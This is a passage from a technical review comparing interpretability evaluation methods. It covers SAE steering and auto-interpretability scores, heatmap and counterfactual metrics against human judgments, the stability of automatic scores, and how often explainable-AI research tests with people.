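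The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. It was 0.18 with 160 active features and slightly negative with 520 or more. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 was statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs only with others of the same sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore exist because sparsity affects both scores.

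Many features barely affect what the model writes, so Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed its confidence about the next token. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Interpretability had a correlation of only −0.07 with the percentage improvement in steering. They report this as the correlation with interpretability vanishing after selection, but they are not comparing interpretability with the steering score itself, and an SAE that steers badly at first can improve by a large percentage and still steer badly. Interpretability did not predict which SAEs would gain most from selection, but it may still matter among the features that steer best.

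Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, question the importance of sparsity. They labeled features with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. If a feature was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label. They kept the best matches from each site and dropped features that had little effect on the model's output. With the remaining features, SAEs steered the model about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, on several of the sites' topics. Asking the model to mention the topic still worked better.

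Jørgensen and Hansen found that very sparse SAEs, with about 10 active features per token, did not steer much better than denser ones. They contrast this with Wang's results, but the two studies measured different things. Wang's correlation measures whether the more readable SAEs in a group also steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen compared how well sparse and dense SAEs steer once someone has chosen good features from each. Readability could therefore predict steering best among sparse SAEs even if dense ones steer just as well.

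Their experiment also points to a problem with using steering to judge features. AxBench rewards an answer for including the concept named in the feature's label, so a feature with a strong effect scores zero if its label describes something else. Random features with their existing Neuronpedia labels steered much worse than the features Jørgensen and Hansen had selected and relabeled. Selection explains some of that difference, since the selected features also did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The auto-interpretability score depends on a written label too, so part of Wang's correlation may reflect how easily a language model can label an SAE's features rather than how well those features work.

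## Comparing results across studies

The studies described so far measure interpretability in percentages, dollars, seconds, correlations and numbers of connections. The table lists thirteen of them, with the baseline needed to interpret each score.

| Study | Who or what judges | Task | Unit | Baseline | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Laypeople | Work out a model's output by hand | Share correct | 50% | People can do the calculation |
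| Lage and colleagues | Laypeople | Apply a set of rules | Seconds | Simpler rules | The rules are hard to use |
| Hase and Bansal | Students | Predict a model's output | Change in accuracy | The same people before the explanations | The explanations helped |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Laypeople | Predict a model's price | Dollars of error | Other presentations of the model | People predict the model badly |
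| Mayne and colleagues | Language models | Predict another model's answer | Normalized gain | Accuracy without the explanation | The explanation helped |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | The network under test | Classify an image as pixels disappear | Deletion area | Removal in random order | The heatmap missed important pixels |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 | Predict a neuron's activation on each token | Correlation | 0 | Predictions rise and fall with the activation |
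| Paulo and colleagues | Llama | Say which texts activate a feature | Balanced accuracy | 50% | The explanation separates active texts from inactive ones |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two researchers, language models | Find the text that does not activate a feature | Share correct | 20% | The active texts have something in common |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel | Laypeople | Pick the image that activates a unit more | Share correct | 50% | People recognize what strongly activates the unit |
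| Elhage and colleagues | Three researchers | Look for one rule that explains a neuron | Share of neurons | An ordinary network | More neurons look readable |
| Wu and colleagues | A program | Fit a decision tree to a network | Questions per example | The network without a penalty | The tree takes longer to follow |
| Gao and colleagues | A program | Find the smallest circuit for a task | Connections | An ordinary model that predicts equally well | The circuit has more parts |

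For five of these measures (seconds, dollars of error, deletion area, questions and connections), a lower score is better. The percentages look easier to compare, but they start from different chance levels. Dividing a score's distance above chance by the largest possible distance corrects for this:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

People got 77% right on Slack's decision trees, where chance was 50%. Paulo and Belrose got 64% right on the intruder test, where chance was 20%. Corrected for chance, the two scores are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. This doesn't mean people understand an SAE feature as well as a decision tree, because the tasks were different. Slack's participants followed a complete flowchart, while Paulo and Belrose looked for a common theme in four short texts.

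Studies that use the same task can report results differently. Hase and Bansal subtract accuracy without explanations from accuracy with them, and Mayne and colleagues divide that difference by the largest possible gain. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 70% in one study and from 80% to 90% in another. The difference is 10 points in both, but the ratio is higher in the first (1.17 against 1.13) and the normalized gain is higher in the second (50% against 25%). Readers can compute all three measures if a paper reports both accuracies.

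Scores are directly comparable only when the task, test items and baseline match, which rarely happens outside a single study. The scores for Slack's three models can be compared with each other, as can those for Zimmermann's nine networks. Bills and Chen both report simulation scores calculated with the same formula, but they used different texts, and in Chen's experiments shortening the texts alone raised the score by 0.08.

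### Heatmap metrics and human performance

If automatic measures tracked what people can do, researchers could use them as a common scale. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen checked this for heatmaps in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). They showed 320 laypeople photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some people also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another group saw heatmaps of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier. A fourth group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

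| Accuracy | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

About two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group scored below that on dog breeds.

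Nguyen and colleagues found that three common metrics correlated poorly with people's accuracy. One metric, the pointing game, checks whether a heatmap's brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The other two measure how well the heatmap overlaps the box. All three give high scores to heatmaps that mark the object, but the heatmaps of eye-catching objects did this without helping anyone judge the classifier.

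Colin's 2021 experiment tested faithfulness metrics instead. Its 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions on example images, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output on new images without heatmaps. Each person was in only one condition, so practice could not inflate the scores for explanations as it could in Hase and Bansal's design. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier.

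None of the faithfulness metrics seemed to predict which heatmaps would help. The usefulness of each method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM was the best of six methods when people had to discover that a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. People who used it scored 1.34 times as high as the group without explanations. On ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, Grad-CAM was the worst, with a ratio of 0.90, and no method exceeded 1.00. A metric that always ranked the methods in the same order would have been wrong about at least one of these tasks. Colin and colleagues found that measures of how complex a heatmap is, or how hard it is to tell what it highlights, predicted the methods' failures better than the faithfulness metrics did.

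### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's inputs that would change its output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant with debts of $30,000 that it would have approved the loan if the debts had been $20,000. Researchers usually judge these explanations by computed properties, such as how many inputs change and by how much.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these metrics with people's ratings. In the study, 167 people rated 85 explanations for predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one quality score.

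Only one metric, the trust score, had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings across all the explanations. It measures how much closer the changed case lies to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some correlations within individual datasets are larger than the overall figures and point in opposite directions. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the number of inputs changed, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, different metrics correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. However,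 their rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlations mean that people wanted more comprehensive changes for mushrooms and smaller ones for obesity.

Combining the metrics did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on explanations not used to fit it. Even the best kind of model did worse on average than predicting the mean rating every time. This is limited evidence against combining metrics, because each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, and a model with seven inputs can fit noise in so few. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset.

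Noise in the ratings also limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them. Liedeker and colleagues report low agreement between individual raters and modest reliability for the averaged ratings. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric would be expected to correlate with them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, so a metric could fail to match ratings and still track understanding.

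### Agreement on methods and on single items

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found much better agreement between people and an automatic score. The study compared five methods that write short descriptions of neurons in image networks. Mechanical Turk workers marked which images contained the described concept, and the researchers correlated these marks with the neuron's activation. In the automatic version, SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image fits a caption, replaced the workers.

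Earlier studies of this kind showed people only the images that activated a neuron most strongly, so they could not detect descriptions that were too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to cover all images, but labeling a whole collection would have cost about $600 per description. They instead chose 90 images likely to be informative, adjusted the calculation to account for this selection, and paid $0.72 per description. The table gives average correlations. People judged 100 randomly chosen neurons in each network, while for most methods the SigLIP averages cover all the neurons in the layer.

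| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | Transformer, SigLIP | Transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

For the transformer, the five methods rank in the same order by human scores as by SigLIP scores. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranks fourth by SigLIP scores and second by human scores, but its lead of 0.008 over CLIP-Dissect in the human scores is well within the margin of error. Human scores were lower than SigLIP scores in nine of the ten comparisons, so the two agree much more on the order of the methods than on the size of the scores.

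SigLIP was not fully independent of the human test. It helped choose the images that people saw, and Linear Explanations, the winning method, used SigLIP's labels to write its descriptions. The paper's preferred version of the human score also starts from SigLIP's estimates, so some of the agreement between SigLIP and people is built in. The human columns above come from the version without that step.

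An automatic score can rank methods correctly even if it is unreliable for a single neuron. Suppose the true score is 0.20 for every description from one method and 0.15 for every description from another, but each automatic score has a random error of about 0.10. For any one neuron, the worse description will get the higher automatic score about 36% of the time. Averaging over 100 neurons reduces the error to 0.01, and the worse method then gets the higher average only about once in 5,000 comparisons. Oikarinen and colleagues expected even their human scores to be off by about 16% for a typical neuron.

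Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favors one method. If SigLIP overrated simple one-word concepts, it would overrate every method that produces them, no matter how many neurons the researchers tested. Good agreement on single items doesn't necessarily settle the order of nearly equal methods, such as the SAE designs in Jin's human check. The Machine Interpretability Score matched the human ranking of nine networks, but that is little help in judging one particular unit.

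### Changing the test while the feature stays the same

Single scores can be unstable even when the judge never changes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study from ETH Zürich, measured how much auto-interpretability scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. The researchers used two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed to score about 250 features in each experiment. They varied four things, one at a time:

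- The corpus was the Pile (the mixed collection of text on which the SAEs were trained), web pages from a collection called C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
- For the random draw, a program picked ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and repeated this five times.
- The explainer was Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.
- For the wording, Gemini Flash paraphrased each explanation three times.

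Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The study used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the concept in the feature's explanation.

The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It compares how much scores differ between features with how much they differ when someone scores the same feature again:

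$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the variance is 0.02 between features and 0.06 within them, the ICC is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25, so a quarter of the variation comes from lasting differences between features. Averaging nine independent runs would divide the within-feature variance by nine and raise the ICC to 0.75. An ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good, by the convention the study follows.

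Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

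Simulation and detection scores barely changed when a paraphrase replaced the explanation, though this may overstate their stability because the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases. Detection scores also remained reliable when the explainer changed. Fuzzing scores were unreliable in every row, and no score was reliable when the corpus or the random draw changed. The slightly negative values mean the repeated scores had no detectable consistency.

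A low ICC across corpora is not always a problem, since a feature for Python code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. Differences between corpora cannot explain the variation between random draws. For one Pythia feature, the five draws led to almost identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so comparing the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

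Average scores can look steady even when individual features' scores change from draw to draw. Across the five draws, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, although the ICC was only 0.18. Chanin's audit likewise found that an SAE's average auto-interpretability score was highly repeatable. Picking the best features, however, requires individual scores. The ten best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped between draws about as little as two random lists of ten would, which for 250 features is 0.4 features on average. When only the wording changed, the simulation and detection lists for Apertus each kept about nine of their ten features.

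The simulation results need more caution. Pythia's average simulation score varied from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Independent errors would mostly cancel out in an average over more than 200 features, so something must have shifted the scores of many features together. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per text. A correlation based on so few numbers would be very noisy, so these results may not apply to the token-by-token test that Bills introduced.

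The researchers also compared the BatchTopK, Matryoshka and original SAE designs. They divided the variation in scores among the four choices and the design. Design accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the paper gives 15% in one place and 11% in another, both far below the corpus's share. On Pythia, the largest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

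SAE design may still affect interpretability. All three designs work reasonably well, and including a deliberately bad one would have increased design's share. The three may also be about equally readable, in which case a good metric should give them similar scores. But if one paper reports 0.80 for its SAE on Wikipedia and another reports 0.75 on the Pile, the difference is almost no evidence of which SAE is better.

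### What a paper should report

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the evaluation on several random draws before comparing designs. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the lists of best features overlap less than twice as much as chance, the scores are too unstable for comparisons between papers. The study's checklist asks every paper to report five things:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
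- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgment if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the scorer, which the study kept fixed, because Llama 3.1 8B scored barely above chance on the same intruder test that Claude did well on. Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the inactive texts and how well the best rule that doesn't use the explanation does on the same items.

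For explanations outside language models, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for automatic evaluation and no consensus on which metrics to use. The paper reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

### Pooling studies of people

Medical researchers combine many small trials in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that gives more weight to more precise results. Studies of explanations are harder to combine, partly because they measure different outcomes. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who followed the model's price for the invented apartment most closely made the worst mistake.

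Other reviews look at how well people perform. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, who found 44 suitable studies in only nine papers. Studies from one paper usually share a procedure, so these 44 provide less independent evidence than 44 studies from separate papers would. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped more with text than with tabular data. Hase and Bansal's clearest gain was on tabular data, but their participants were predicting a model's output, not making decisions with its help.

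The measured benefit of an explanation can depend on the comparison group. Suppose people make the right decision 70% of the time alone, 80% with a model's prediction, and 81% with the prediction and an explanation. A study without the prediction-only group would attribute a gain of 11 percentage points to the explanation instead of one. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that predictions alone generally improved people's accuracy, but that the added benefit of explanations was inconclusive. The researchers write that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

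Results differ even among studies that include a group shown the model's output without an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing the model's confidence. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that explanations did improve performance. In its experiments, factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions, with each participant randomly assigned to see either an AI score alone or the score with a heatmap.

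A study's result also depends on how often the model is wrong. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that many showed no effect or even harm. Heatmaps usually helped with tasks about the AI, such as judging whether it was right, only when the AI was wrong, and with tasks about the image itself only when the AI was right. Suppose a heatmap makes people 10 percentage points better at spotting wrong predictions but doesn't change how well they judge right ones. The average benefit will be 5 points in a study where half the predictions are wrong, but 1 point in a study where a tenth are wrong.

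Nguyen's results show how large this effect can be. In the full test, where most labels were wrong, heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet. The researchers then left out the images altered to fool the classifier and weighted the rest by how common they are in the full collection. People who saw only the classifier's confidence scored 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps scored up to 88.8%.

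An analyst can put dollars and percentages on one scale by dividing each difference by its standard deviation, but trust and accuracy are still different outcomes. Some papers also omit information needed for this calculation. Of the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number.

### How often researchers test with people

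Suh's 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI that their search found. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review they cite, found a rate of one in five. The two figures are compatible because they come from different sets of papers and different ways of counting tests.

The review examines how 312 papers evaluated the explanation methods they introduced at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Suh's 18,254 papers include any whose title or abstract uses a term such as "explainable AI", apart from reviews. Many of these may only apply an existing method to a new problem, and nobody would expect all of them to test it on people.

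Suh and colleagues also checked for human tests only in the 237 relevant papers that matched certain phrases, and 128 of those (54%) reported one. Their count therefore misses papers that describe their tests in other words. Nguyen's abstract, for example, mentions a "user study" but never uses the term "explainable AI", so the published search would leave it out of both the 128 and the 18,254.

If the one-in-five rate applied to the whole field, Suh's search would have missed more than 3,500 studies. Suh and colleagues consider a smaller error, noting that even ten times as many human tests would raise the share to only 7%. The true share for the whole field is probably between 0.7% and 20%. For new methods at leading conferences, one in five is the better estimate, though it predates most work on explaining language models. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which searched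 specifically for user studies of explanations, found 97 that met its criteria but gives no comparable count of papers without user studies.

None of these counts covers what companies do internally. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, five of them at large technology companies. Those five said they almost always default to automatic judges for evaluating open-ended text, because they need results quickly and can seldom wait for human labels. A professor in the study described a compromise in which people label a small part of the data and researchers compare those labels with the automatic scores. A small sample makes this comparison imprecise. Jin's correlation of 0.74 between people and the automatic judge came from 30 features, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.
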